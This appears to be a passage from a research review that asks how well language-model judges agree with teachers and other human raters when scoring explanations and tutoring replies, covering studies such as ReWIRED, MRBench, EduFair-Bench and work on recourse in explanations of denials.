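| Readability | Difficulty of the passage | Flesch-Kincaid grade, based on sentence and word length |
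| Coherence | Logical connection between sentences | Frequency of conjunctions and linking words |

The researchers scored the dialogues in three ways. The four teachers rated, on a three-point scale, how far each measure was present in the dialogue and how much it contributed to the explanation at that level of knowledge. A program applied the counting rules. GPT-4o received the full dialogue and answered a question about each measure, such as how well the explainer checks the student's understanding, on a scale from 0 to 10.

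The teachers judged most of the function measures to be more present when the explainee knew less, including questions about prior knowledge and both ways of combining rules with examples. GPT-4o's average scores followed a similar trend across the five levels, while the counts for the function measures were noisy and showed no consistent trend. Anagnostopoulou and colleagues conclude that the model's scores "align remarkably well" with the teachers' judgments and that capturing the function of an explanation requires a model judge.

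These counting rules are a weak baseline. The rule for adaptation, for example, counts synonyms, which have little to do with whether an explainer took up what a child had just said. The case for the model judge therefore depends on how closely its scores match the teachers'.

### Agreement on averages and on single dialogues

The published comparison gives five averages per measure, one for each level of explainee, each covering 26 dialogues. The appendices add the teachers' ratings of how much each measure contributed, GPT-4o's scores for form, and the wording of its questions. Neither the main text nor the appendices report a correlation or any other measure of agreement on individual dialogues. They also don't report how far the teachers agreed with one another on these ratings, so there is no level of human agreement to compare the model with.

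Similar averages are compatible with a judge that cannot tell a good explanation from a bad one. Suppose a judge gives every conversation with a child the teachers' average score for children, every conversation with a teenager their average for teenagers, and so on. Its five averages will match the teachers' perfectly, but it can't pick out the best of the 26 conversations with children, or the worst. Even a correlation over all 130 dialogues could flatter this judge, because it would equal

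$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{levels}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{total}}}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{total}}$ is the variance of the teachers' scores over all the dialogues and $\sigma^2_{\text{levels}}$ is the part that comes from differences between the five levels. If the level accounts for 36% of the variance, the judge reaches a correlation of 0.60 without distinguishing between any two dialogues at the same level. To find out whether a judge can do that, researchers have to compare its scores with the teachers' separately within each level.

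Other studies' results for single dialogues vary too much to fill the gap. In *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), four model judges agreed with the human consensus on maths tutoring dialogues, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.91. In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), the rank correlation between model and human ratings of linguistic quality was at most 0.45 on 12 clinical training dialogues, but the human raters barely agreed with each other either.

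Human agreement may be low for the Wired dialogues as well. In *Is ChatGPT a Better Explainer than My Professor?*, Li, Alshomary and Muresan (2024) asked three freelancers to rank three versions of the explainer's next turn in 11 of the conversations with undergraduates. One version was what the expert had said, and GPT-4 wrote the other two. The agreement score was 0.42 for the best pair of raters but only 0.167 for all three. The freelancers ranked the expert's words last in 59% of cases, perhaps partly because transcribed speech looks untidy beside written text. They weren't teachers and rated turns instead of whole dialogues, so the teachers may have agreed more. If the teachers didn't, averages over 26 dialogues could still look smooth even though the rating of any one dialogue was unreliable.

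The teachers and GPT-4o also answered different questions. The teachers rated how far a feature was *present*, while GPT-4o rated *how well* the explainer did it. An expert talking to a colleague has little reason to ask about prior knowledge, so a teacher can rate that feature as barely present without criticising the expert, whereas a low score for how well the expert inquired sounds like a criticism. The "teaching model" measure concerns the order of the acts, but the published question for GPT-4o covers only how coherent the text is for the explainee's level.

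GPT-4o's scores for form are even harder to interpret. Rescaled to 0–1, they mostly lie between 0.8 and 0.9 at every level. In the main text, Anagnostopoulou and colleagues say this confirms the teachers' view that form is important for every audience, but in the appendix they suggest that the wording of the questions may be responsible. The wording seems more likely to matter. Most of these questions ask whether something is appropriate "for the explainee's level", and good experts presumably do adjust their language to their listener. However, a lenient judge that rated everything as appropriate would produce the same flat scores, and we can't tell from the averages which explanation is correct.

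### Recognising the listener

For the function measures, a judge could reproduce the teachers' trend just by recognising who the explainee is. Experts usually ask children what they already know. Suppose the judge infers from a transcript that the explainee is a child and, on that basis alone, gives the explainer a 9 for prior knowledge. When it infers that the explainee is a professor, it predicts fewer such questions and gives a 3. Its average scores would fall from child to colleague, as the teachers' do, but it would also give a 9 to an explainer who never asked the child anything.

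The explainee's level is easy to recognize in the Wired transcripts because experts discuss different things with colleagues than with children, and the judge is also given the explainee's own words. The judge may not even have had to infer the level. The prompt for labelling teaching acts named the explainee's role, and the prompt for the rating task may have named it too, but Anagnostopoulou and colleagues publish only the questions from that prompt.

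Other research suggests that text often reveals something about its reader or writer. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reanalysed role-played conversations that earlier researchers had used to study whether a language model infers what its user is like. A simple classifier using only the frequency of words and letter sequences identified the user's education with 97% accuracy and age with 98%. In *Speaking the Right Language*, Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 estimate people's expertise from their messages to Microsoft's Copilot. Its ratings on a three-level scale matched human labels at least 70% of the time, although that is less impressive if most users were novices, as GPT-4's own labels suggest.

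The explainer's words alone can be enough for people to tell who an explanation is meant for. In *ELI-Why* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025), people judged whether a short explanation was meant for someone with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. They were right for 79% of the explanations that the researchers had picked from the web for each level, but for only about half of those that GPT-4 had written.

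In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), a model guessed people's age from their conversations better than chance, but did no better than chance on their education. Those conversations may have had little to do with what the people had studied. *Wired*, by contrast, chose its explainees because they differed in how much they knew about the topic, so their level should be much easier to recognise.

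We can't tell from the five averages whether GPT-4o relied on the explainee's level. The trend is at least partly real, because the freelancers who labelled the original Wired turns also found more checking questions in conversations with less knowledgeable people. A judge that noticed each question would produce the same downward trend as one that relied only on the explainee's level.

The teachers' overall ratings show a consistent trend across levels, but the counts used for the function measures do not, even though they are based on reference labels that come largely from the same teachers. This makes the objection more serious. Perhaps counting is too crude, as Anagnostopoulou and colleagues believe, since a single good question can do more than a long series of poor ones. But the teachers also knew whom the expert was talking to, and their ratings may partly reflect what they expected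 of a lesson for a child. If so, the model and the teachers could agree partly because they share an assumption about how people teach children.

Researchers could test which account is right by deleting the expert's questions about prior knowledge from a conversation with a child, or adding some to a conversation with a colleague, and leaving everything else unchanged. The judge's scores should change if they depend on the explanation, but stay roughly the same if they depend on the explainee's level.

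The difference matters in practice because the listener is usually fixed. A school comparing two tutoring programs for ten-year-olds wants to know which one explains better, and a judge that had learned only how people generally talk to ten-year-olds would give both the same score. Feldhus reported in 2024 that the earlier version of the measures "match the five expertise levels well", but a measure of quality also has to separate good and bad explanations for the same audience.

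### Everyday explanations that fail

The Wired dialogues are poorly suited to studying bad explanations because the explainers are experts, the setting is controlled, and someone signals a lack of understanding in only 17 of the 1,550 original turns. In *Modeling the Quality of Dialogical Explanations*, Alshomary, Lange and colleagues (2024) collected conversations that fail more often. Their 399 dialogues, each at least six turns long, come from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations and strangers reply.

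Three freelance editors scored each dialogue from 1 (the explanation failed and no understanding is visible) to 5 (the explanation was fully satisfactory and understanding is clearly visible). Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.61, fairly good for a judgment of this kind. About a quarter of the dialogues received a 1 and another quarter a 5, so this collection, unlike the Wired one, has many failed explanations for a judge to detect.

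In these dialogues, a good teaching act was weak evidence of a good explanation. Explainers tested the other person's understanding only 17 times in the whole collection, and about half of those tests were in dialogues with the lowest score. Alshomary and colleagues suggest that explainers may ask such questions only after an explanation has gone wrong. The sample is very small, but the "understanding" measure in IXQuisite would count these tests in the explainers' favor. Disagreement was a much clearer sign of a poor explanation, as 59% of the disagreeing statements were in dialogues with the lowest score.

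Alshomary and colleagues then trained two language models, both small by current standards, to predict the scores. Their best model was off by 1.05 points on average, compared with 1.42 for always guessing the average score. It did best when the input also labeled what each turn did, such as asking, informing or disagreeing. It reached most of its accuracy with only the first 70% of the conversation. These results show modest skill at predicting how satisfied a person will appear to be. Unlike the ReWIRED comparison, they were measured on individual dialogues.

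However, the scale combines satisfaction with understanding. Alshomary and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators had to guess how much the explainee understood and sometimes guessed wrong. Someone who keeps objecting, for example, may have understood the explanation and found a flaw in it.

Nobody tested the explainees in any of these collections, and the teachers' ratings, the counts and GPT-4o's scores for ReWIRED are all based on the transcripts alone. Other researchers have tested explainees after explanatory dialogues, for example in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025).

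## Model ratings of tutoring

Raters can ask more definite questions about a tutor's reply to a student's mistake than about a whole conversation on black holes. For example, they can ask whether the tutor noticed the mistake or gave away the answer. Many comparisons of model and human ratings of tutoring therefore focus on single replies, usually in school mathematics, and report agreement on individual items, unlike the published results for the Wired dialogues. This agreement ranges from worse than chance to perfect.

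### MRBench

Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, built a benchmark called MRBench from 192 conversations that each end with a student's mistake or confusion. Human tutors taught real primary-school pupils in 60 of the conversations and a language model playing a middle-school student in the other 132. The researchers collected 1,596 replies, with seven language models and an expert tutor responding to every conversation and novice tutors responding only to the 60 with real pupils. Four annotators labelled the replies on eight dimensions, with three possible labels for each, usually "yes", "to some extent" and "no".

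Suppose a student has just said that 5 × 6 is 50. These invented replies would each fall short on one of the dimensions:

| Dimension | What the annotator decides | A reply that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | Whether the tutor recognised that there was a mistake | "Good. What is 5 × 7?" |
| Mistake location | Whether the reply points accurately to the mistake | "Something went wrong there." |
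| Revealing of the answer | Whether the reply gives a final answer, right or wrong | "It's 30." |
| Providing guidance | Whether the reply offers correct and relevant help, such as a hint | "Have another go." |
| Actionability | Whether the student can tell what to do next | "Times tables take practice." |
| Coherence | Whether the reply fits what the student said | "You said 35, which is close." |
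| Tutor tone | Whether the reply is encouraging, neutral or offensive | "That is incorrect." |
| Human-likeness | Whether the reply sounds natural | "Input invalid. Resubmit answer." |

The annotators had to judge each dimension independently. For example, a reply that just asks for 24 × 10 offers no guidance, but the student knows what to do next. Separate labels also show differences that an overall score would hide. GPT-4 recognised the mistake in 94% of its replies, compared with 76% for the expert tutors. But it revealed the answer in 47% of its replies, compared with 9% for the tutors. Maurya and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was good at answering questions and relatively poor at tutoring.

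All four annotators had postgraduate degrees in computer science. Maurya and colleagues did not require teaching experience, reasoning that the annotators understood the mathematics and could judge the replies as a potential user would. That is reasonable for deciding whether a reply contains the answer, but less so for deciding whether a hint would help a ten-year-old. The annotators agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.71 on the 40 conversations that two of them labelled independently. Trained people can therefore apply the labels consistently, though teachers might choose different ones.

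Maurya and colleagues then gave the task to two model judges: Prometheus 2, a model trained to evaluate text, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model. For both judges, most of the correlations with the human labels were negative. Human-likeness was the exception, with a low positive correlation. One possible reason for the negative correlations is that the judges favoured complete, helpful answers and so rewarded tutors for solving the problem, which the annotators counted as a fault.

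This result is too narrow to establish that model judges are unreliable on teaching, though later papers cite it as evidence of that. It comes from two weak judges and a single prompt, and Maurya and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. Prometheus 2 had not learned these dimensions, apart from human-likeness, and it works best with a reference answer, which tutoring rarely has because many replies can be good. The result does show that training a model as a judge does not automatically enable it to judge teaching.

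### The BEA 2025 shared task

The BEA 2025 shared task was a competition named after a series of workshops on language technology for education. Teams built systems to predict which of three labels human annotators had given a tutor's reply on each of four MRBench dimensions: mistake identification, mistake location, guidance and actionability. Teams could train their systems on labelled examples, an advantage the two judges in MRBench did not have.

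In *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026) report best macro-F1 scores of about 0.58 to 0.72, depending on the dimension. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. If 80% of the replies deserved a "yes", a system that always answered "yes" would be right 80% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.30.

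The human annotators had a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.65, which is on a different scale. A simple model allows a rough comparison. Suppose a second annotator repeats the first one's label with probability $\kappa$, and otherwise picks a label at random, using each as often as the first annotator does. Then, however common each label is,

$$\text{macro-F1} = \kappa + \frac{1-\kappa}{3}$$

A kappa of 0.65 corresponds to a macro-F1 of about 0.77. The best systems' macro-F1 scores of 0.58 on the hardest dimension and 0.72 on the easiest correspond to kappas of about 0.37 and 0.58. On this estimate, the best systems were far from human agreement on the hardest dimension and fairly close to it on the easiest. The estimate is crude because real disagreements are not random. Many probably concern whether a reply deserves "to some extent", which would lower the human figure as well.

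### Comparisons with experienced tutors and teachers

A large general-purpose model did better without any such training. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether a model can work out from recorded lessons what expert tutors do but cannot put into words. They used GPT-4o to score replies to students' mistakes. To check its scores, they had four undergraduates and four doctoral students, all maths tutors, rate 40 replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. The tutors had an average of 35 months of tutoring experience, and each reply received ratings from six of them.

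The rank correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the tutors' was 0.71 overall. It was 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, the criterion closest to informing the student. Cho and colleagues had defined a useful reply as one that leads students to correct themselves instead of giving them the answer. Noise in the tutors' ratings does not explain the difference between caring and usefulness, because the tutors' average ratings were about equally reliable for both (intraclass correlations of about 0.80 and 0.82, respectively). For sounding human, the correlation was 0.53, but the tutors' reliability was only about 0.6, so disagreement among them may account for more of the shortfall.

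These correlations compare the average ratings of six tutors with the average ratings from ten runs of GPT-4o, so a single run would agree less with a single tutor. A reliability of 0.82 for six tutors implies about 0.43 for one. With 40 replies, the estimates are also imprecise, and the true correlation for usefulness could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.7. The replies came from novices, experts and GPT-4o itself under several kinds of instruction. Some of the agreement may therefore come from telling these sources apart, which is easier than ranking two replies from the same tutor.

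*EduDial* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports even higher correlations, 0.90 (Pearson) and 0.91 (Spearman), between ratings by GPT-4o and by five experienced maths teachers. Both rated simulated lessons on 11 dimensions, such as feedback, adaptability and coverage of the material, and the teachers' agreement with one another averaged a kappa of 0.76. Averaged over the 36 lessons that each AI tutor gave, the ratings are nearly the same. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received 4.19 out of 5 from GPT-4o and 4.22 from the teachers for overall quality. But the tutors' averages varied widely, from below 3 to about 4.5. If the correlations also compare such averages, they show that GPT-4o can rank AI tutors but, like the averages for the Wired dialogues, do not show that it can judge single lessons.

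### Judges with detailed rubrics

The highest agreement on individual replies comes from *EduFair-Bench*, a benchmark that tests whether AI tutors treat students differently according to, for example, their gender or first language. The researchers adapted the MRBench dimensions into five yes-or-no criteria. They merged mistake identification with mistake location and dropped coherence and human-likeness. (They considered model judges unreliable on human-likeness, although it was the one dimension with positive correlations in MRBench.)

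They also replaced short definitions with step-by-step instructions. To decide whether a tutor guided the student towards the next step, for example, annotators checked whether the reply contained a question or task, whether that question was specific, whether the tutor answered it in the same reply, and whether it moved the student closer to a solution. Three researchers in AI and education refined these instructions over four workshops and then labelled 180 tutor replies independently. The judge was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights:

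| Criterion | Agreement among the researchers | Agreement of the judge with them |
|---|---|---|
| Softens the correction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recognises the mistake | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Gives away the answer or a key step | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Guides the student to the next step | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Leaves the student with something to do | 0.81 | 0.79 |

On every criterion, the judge agreed with the researchers almost as well as they agreed with one another, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha. However, the researchers appear to have refined the instructions on the same 180 replies they later used to measure agreement. The instructions may settle fewer of the difficult cases in other conversations, which would leave more room for disagreement. The annotators were also specialists in educational AI, not practising teachers.

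The judge's remaining errors on the last two criteria tended to be lenient. In one simulated chemistry lesson, the tutor asked whether the student could recall why a state of matter is called "supercritical", then immediately said that it had to do with passing a critical point. The judge gave the tutor credit for guiding the student and for leaving the student something to do, but the researchers gave credit for neither because the student had nothing left to work out. The judge's instructions explicitly excluded questions that the tutor answers, but the judge seems to have responded to the presence of a question anyway.

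This leniency matters little for comparing how a tutor treats two groups of students, since it should raise both groups' scores alike. It matters more to a school that wants to know whether the tutor makes students think, because a tutor that asks many questions and answers them all itself would get too high a score from this judge.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, used a language model to judge whole conversations in which an AI tutor tries to convince a student that an argument is flawed. One such argument is that a politician is unfit for office because of a friend's scandals. The judge, QwQ-32B, passed or failed the tutor on eight criteria, including staying on topic, not giving in to the student's bad arguments, asking for evidence and explaining technical terms. Three people with experience of linguistic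 annotation labelled 100 simulated conversations and resolved their disagreements. For each criterion, the researchers compared the judge's decisions with these labels on 30 conversations, half passes and half failures. The judge's F1 score averaged more than 73%.

The annotators had found the long conversations difficult, so Shi and colleagues then inspected the human labels themselves and reported that the judge was right at least 80% of the time on every criterion. This figure deserves less weight than the first one, because the researchers' corrections would tend to favour the judge if they knew its verdicts or looked hardest at the labels it disagreed with. On a sample split evenly between passes and failures, 80% accuracy corresponds to a kappa of 0.60. With only 30 conversations, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 63% to about 90%.

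### Judges that were less discerning than teachers

In some studies, the judge made much weaker distinctions than teachers did, or different ones. *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of generating maths and science activities for schools: a single simple prompt, a sequence of specialised model agents, and a group of agents that discussed one another's drafts. A model judge rated 120 activities on an 11-point rubric. It gave every activity full marks for fitting the learning objectives and for active learning, and its average totals were all between 9.9 and 10.6. On a second rubric with 17 criteria, its averages were between 65.5 and 67.8 out of 68.

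Wang and colleagues call the judge less discerning than the 20 teachers who reviewed 30 of the activities. In written comments, the teachers praised the activities from the group discussion as creative and ready for use, and called some of the others generic or incomplete. This contrast is much less clear in their scores. The teachers' average totals on the 11-point rubric were also high, from 9.05 to 10.05, and they agreed with one another no more than chance would predict (kappa of −0.016). On the same 30 activities, the judge's averages put the three methods in the same order as the teachers' averages did, but covered a range half as wide.

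The comparison is therefore mostly between the teachers' comments and the judge's numbers. The rubric had no criterion for creativity, so it may have been more at fault than the judge. Wang and colleagues make a similar argument about standard rubrics. A fairer test would ask the judge and the teachers to choose the activity they would use in class and explain why. Still, whatever the cause, a criterion on which every activity receives full marks is useless for comparing them.

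Pairwise comparisons avoid this ceiling, because the judge has to choose. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed annotators 210 pairs of excerpts from maths tutoring. In each pair, one tutor was human and the other was an AI system, but the annotators were not told this. For each of four qualities (engagement, empathy, scaffolding and conciseness), they chose the better tutor or declared a tie. Five annotators rated each pair. All 35 annotators said they had teaching experience, but nobody verified this. Three large language models each made the same comparisons twice, once in each order.

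People slightly preferred the AI tutor to the human tutor on all four qualities, and models overwhelmingly did. In the people's votes, the AI tutor led by 13 percentage points on empathy but by only 5 on engagement, a gap that could be due to chance. The models' scores for individual pairs correlated only weakly with the people's. If the models nearly always chose the AI tutor, they could rarely have agreed with people on the pairs where people preferred the human tutor.

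Pal Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that language models may be biased towards text written by language models. The human tutors also made spelling and punctuation mistakes, so the models may instead have preferred polished writing. Repeating the comparison with the human tutors' spelling corrected would help to distinguish these explanations.

The annotators' votes are also an unreliable standard. Agreement between annotators was low, with kappas between 0.11 and 0.25, so even a perfect judge could not have predicted their votes well. The annotators also tended to rate the human tutors' scaffolding lower, relative to the AI tutor's, when more of the human tutors' messages were meant as scaffolding. The human tutors may have scaffolded badly, or the annotators may not have recognised scaffolding in a five-turn excerpt.

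A third study, *LLM-Human Alignment in Evaluating Teacher Questioning Practices* (Hou, Fütterer and colleagues, 2025), compared the evidence that language models and a trained rater gave for their scores. It used transcripts of German lessons on quadratic equations, divided into 16-minute segments. Trained raters had watched the lessons on video and scored each segment for how much thinking the teacher's questions demanded, from 1 for a segment full of requests to recall a formula to 4 for one that emphasised questions asking students to analyse or justify. The researchers chose one rater who had marked the relevant passages in detail, and asked GPT-4o and o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, to score the same 28 segments and quote their evidence.

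GPT-4o's scores agreed best with the chosen rater's when the prompt told it to find and classify the questions first (weighted kappa 0.33). The rater agreed more closely with other trained raters (0.48). With the same prompt, GPT-4o found only 21% of the passages that the rater had marked as evidence. The o1 model found 52%, although its scores agreed less well with the rater's (0.23). The rater often marked a teacher's indirect prompts, such as announcing the next substitution and leaving the class to carry it out, while o1 marked more of the short requests for a number.

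The rater's marks were working notes, so an unmarked question may have seemed too obvious to write down. The rater also had the video, which the models did not. Even so, these results are another reason not to assume that a model whose score matches the expert's has detected the same things. Feedback from GPT-4o might give a teacher roughly the right grade but support it with the wrong examples.

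### Why the results differ so much

Three explanations could account for the spread: some studies used stronger models, some used narrower criteria, and some compared the judge with annotators who had been through a long process of agreeing on what to look for. The studies differ in all three respects at once:

| Study | Judge | What it rated | Agreement among people | Agreement of the judge with people |
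|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maurya and colleagues | Two small models | Single replies, eight dimensions | Kappa 0.71 | Mostly negative correlations |
| *EduFair-Bench* | gpt-oss-120b | Single replies, five yes-or-no criteria | Alpha 0.81 to 1.00 | Alpha 0.79 to 1.00 |
| Cho and colleagues | GPT-4o, ten runs | Single replies, three scores from 0 to 10 | ICC about 0.8 for six tutors | Rank correlation 0.71 |
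| Pal Chowdhury and colleagues | Three large models | Pairs of excerpts, four broad qualities | Kappa 0.11 to 0.25 | Weak correlations |
| Hou and colleagues | GPT-4o and o1 | 16 minutes of a lesson, one score from 1 to 4 | Weighted kappa 0.48 | Weighted kappa 0.17 to 0.33 |

The strength of the model matters. The MRBench criteria were fairly narrow and the human labels were consistent, so the poor correlations must come mostly from the judges or their prompt. Hou and colleagues also cite earlier work in which GPT-4 rated emotional support in classrooms better than GPT-3.5 did. But strength alone doesn't make a model a reliable judge. GPT-4o agreed well with tutors about how caring a set of replies was, but only moderately with the same tutors about how useful those replies were. o1, the stronger reasoner, was no better than GPT-4o at scoring teachers' questions.

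The better results of 2026 also don't depend on recent models. GPT-4o was already available when Maurya and colleagues published MRBench, so a stronger judge might have done much better on it even then. All of these judges are much weaker than today's best models, whose agreement with teachers could be higher.

Narrower criteria seem to help even weak models. In a study described by Hou and colleagues, Whitehill and LoCasale-Crouch had Llama 2, an old open-weight model, look for specific behaviours in each of a teacher's utterances. They combined the findings into an overall rating with a simple statistical formula, and the results agreed with human raters almost as well as the raters agreed with each other. By contrast, both people and models disagreed on the broad judgments in the table.

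A tutor can meet a narrow criterion without teaching anything. Petukhova and colleagues used GPT-5 to check tutors' replies for factual errors, and about half the replies from SocraticLM, an older tutoring model, passed. When they read the replies, they found that this was partly because SocraticLM often asked generic questions instead of addressing the student's misconception, so it made few claims that could be wrong.

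The effect of training annotators is harder to isolate. *EduFair-Bench* reached high agreement after four workshops, but the 14 raters of the German lessons had an average weighted kappa of only 0.23, even though they had trained intensively and passed quality checks. It is probably much easier to train people to agree on whether a reply contains the answer than on how to characterize 16 minutes of questions.

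Training can also produce agreement on a convention. The instructions for *EduFair-Bench* classify words such as "almost" or "not quite" as softening a correction. A judge given the same instructions can reproduce the researchers' labels perfectly, even if teachers would not consider the tone kind. That agreement is enough for someone who accepts the convention, but it does not show that the judge shares a teacher's judgment.

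Researchers could tell the three explanations apart by changing one factor at a time. Running a current model on the MRBench labels, with the original prompt, would show how much a stronger judge helps when the criteria and annotators stay the same. Running MRBench's two small judges on the 180 replies in *EduFair-Bench*, with the final instructions, would show how far detailed criteria can compensate for a weak model. Both sets of labels are public, so these tests would cost little.

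Testing the effect of training would require new labels. Practising teachers who had not attended the workshops could label fresh replies, with half the teachers using the full instructions and half using only a one-sentence definition of each criterion. If the judge's ratings matched the labels from both groups, it would be detecting something teachers recognise without special training. If they matched only the labels from teachers who had the full instructions, the judge's high scores would mostly show that people and models can follow the same rules.

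## Which questions about an explanation models answer well

A rater judging a leaflet about a new blood-pressure tablet can ask whether it has a particular feature (does it mention dizziness?), whether its content is correct, whether acting on it would work (would patients who followed it take the tablet safely?) and whether it is good for the people who will read it. In the tutoring studies, models tended to do better on narrow questions than on broad ones. A more specific hypothesis is that a model judges well when it can find the answer in the text, and badly when the answer depends on the reader or on outside facts. Studies of public benefits, software, medicine and film recommendations can be used to test this.

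### Denied requests

Most of these studies differ from one another in their texts, judges and questions at once. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, asked the same judges different questions about the same explanations. Each explanation was meant to show a person why a rule system had denied their request, such as an application for US public housing or student aid, or for access to a computer system.

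In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the $100,000 limit and also owned a home suitable to live in. Either fact bars admission. Google's Gemma-4-12B correctly explained that the assets exceeded the limit and cited the right regulation, but if the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, it would be denied again because of the home.

Arunkumar calls the missing property "recourse validity". An explanation has it if some change to the facts it cites, without changing what the person asked for, would get the request allowed. This can be calculated instead of judged. Each of the seven rule systems in the study is a program that takes between five and ten facts, with at most 5,376 possible combinations. For every denial, the software finds each smallest set of facts that forces the denial, which counts as one reason. A language model then lists the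 facts that the explanation cites. The explanation offers recourse exactly when

$$C \cap R \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every reason } R$$

where $C$ is the set of cited facts that the person can change without asking for something else. If the explanation leaves out a reason entirely, that reason still forces a denial, whatever the person does about the cited facts. If the cited facts include at least one from every reason, no reason survives intact, and some change will succeed. The family's two reasons have no fact in common, so its explanation had to cite both.

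In six of the seven systems, no single correct reason was enough in at least 95% of the denials with several reasons. The exception was a set of access rules modelled on GitHub, the code-sharing site, where the reasons share a fact. Twenty language models wrote explanations. For denials with several reasons, 17,859 explanations named at least one complete and true reason, but 37% of those would still have left the person denied.

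The calculation is exact, but the list of cited facts can contain errors. When Arunkumar labelled 200 explanations by hand, the verdict on recourse was the same for 95% of them.

### Three questions about a denial

Three models then judged 2,800 explanations each, all of denials with several reasons. For each explanation, the judge also received the case and the person's request, and gave three ratings from 1 to 5: whether the reasons were true, whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request allowed, and how good the explanation was overall.

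Arunkumar measured how well each rating picked out the explanations that offered recourse, using a statistic called AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen good explanation gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(r_{\text{good}} > r_{\text{bad}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(r_{\text{good}} = r_{\text{bad}})$$

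Suppose a judge rates three good explanations 5, 4 and 4, and two bad ones 4 and 2. The good explanation is rated higher in four of the six possible pairs and tied in two. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random ratings give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC doesn't depend on how common bad explanations are, but it also doesn't measure how lenient the judge is. A judge that gave every good explanation a 5 and every bad one a 4 would have an AUROC of 1, but a cutoff of 4 or more would accept all the bad explanations.

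| Judge | Are the reasons correct? | Would acting on it work? | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

When asked whether the reasons were correct, the judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5. These ratings were nearly useless for detecting missing recourse, but the judges weren't necessarily wrong. The explanation to the family deserved a high rating for correctness, even though correctness didn't matter much to the family. However, the ratings were also poor at separating explanations that named a reason for the denial from those that named none (AUROC 0.54 to 0.56). This may be partly because some explanations combined a true reason with a false one. They count as successes in this comparison, but a careful judge might mark them down.

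GPT-6 Luna almost always picked the better of two explanations when asked whether acting on them would work. Its failure on the first question therefore didn't happen because it was unable to follow the rules.

The ratings of overall quality are harder to interpret, partly because some of their success came from the question asked just before. When Arunkumar asked GPT-6 Luna one question at a time about 700 of the explanations, the AUROC for quality fell from 0.94 to 0.89, while the AUROC for the outcome question hardly changed. The judges may also have preferred fuller explanations, which are more likely to cover every reason. Among explanations of the same denial, counting the facts cited gives an AUROC of 0.87, so a judge could score well on quality here without checking the rules.

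Qwen3.8-27B did worse when asked directly about the outcome than when asked for a general impression. Only the exact check could reveal this, and three judges are too few to show how strong a model has to be. Stronger models may also fail on difficult cases, because a judge has to work through the same rules as the model writing the explanation. When explaining denials with four or more reasons, even most of the reasoning models offered recourse less than 80% of the time.

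Recourse validity is also a lenient standard, because it requires only that some change to the cited facts would work, even if the explanation never suggests that change. Arunkumar had three small models tell people what to change, then applied their advice exactly as written. The advice worked in 59% to 64% of the explanations that had recourse validity. A judge that matched the exact check perfectly would still have approved the 36% to 41% whose advice failed.

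### Causes and repairs in software

A software failure also has a cause that someone can establish and a repair that someone can test. Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, had 12 people with a background in software engineering, mostly graduate students, rate 24 explanations of failures. The raters saw a short description of the true cause. Three models rated the same explanations. The table compares the models' verdicts with those of individual people:

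| Criterion | Share that people passed | Average agreement of the models with people |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 91% | 86% |
| Gives a clear chain of causes | 78% | 74% |
| Gives concrete next steps | 90% | 88% |
| Is brief | 58% | 58% |

Porbeck and colleagues conclude that model judges are a reliable substitute for people on the first three criteria, which concern cause and action, but not on brevity. The pass rates undermine this conclusion, because a judge that passed every explanation unread would agree with people 91%, 78%, 90% and 58% of the time on the four criteria, at least as often as the models did on average. One of the models, Grok-4.1-fast, passed every explanation for its next steps. Chance-corrected agreement, calculated from the published rates, is between about −0.02 and 0.16 for every model on every criterion.

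The published vote shares imply that a majority of the 12 people passed all 24 explanations on each of the first three criteria, so the models had no clear failures to detect. The study therefore doesn't show whether these models would notice an explanation that blamed the wrong line of code.

In a second, more informative experiment, a model tried to repair each fault with the help of an explanation. A repair succeeded if the failing test then passed. Porbeck and colleagues scored the explanations on the four criteria in the table and on two that a program could compute, readability and references to the code. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and explanations that drew on three kinds of evidence, such as the code, the test and the error message, 89% of repairs succeeded when the explanation scored in the top quarter and 34% when it scored in the bottom quarter. Without an explanation, 50% succeeded. The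 criteria for cause and action predicted success better than those for presentation.

So the ratings contained information about whether an explanation would help, even though they barely agreed with people's ratings. But the same model wrote the explanations, rated them and made the repairs, so it may have rated explanations that suited it more highly. Easier faults are also likely to get both a good explanation and a successful repair.

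### Checklists and missing warnings

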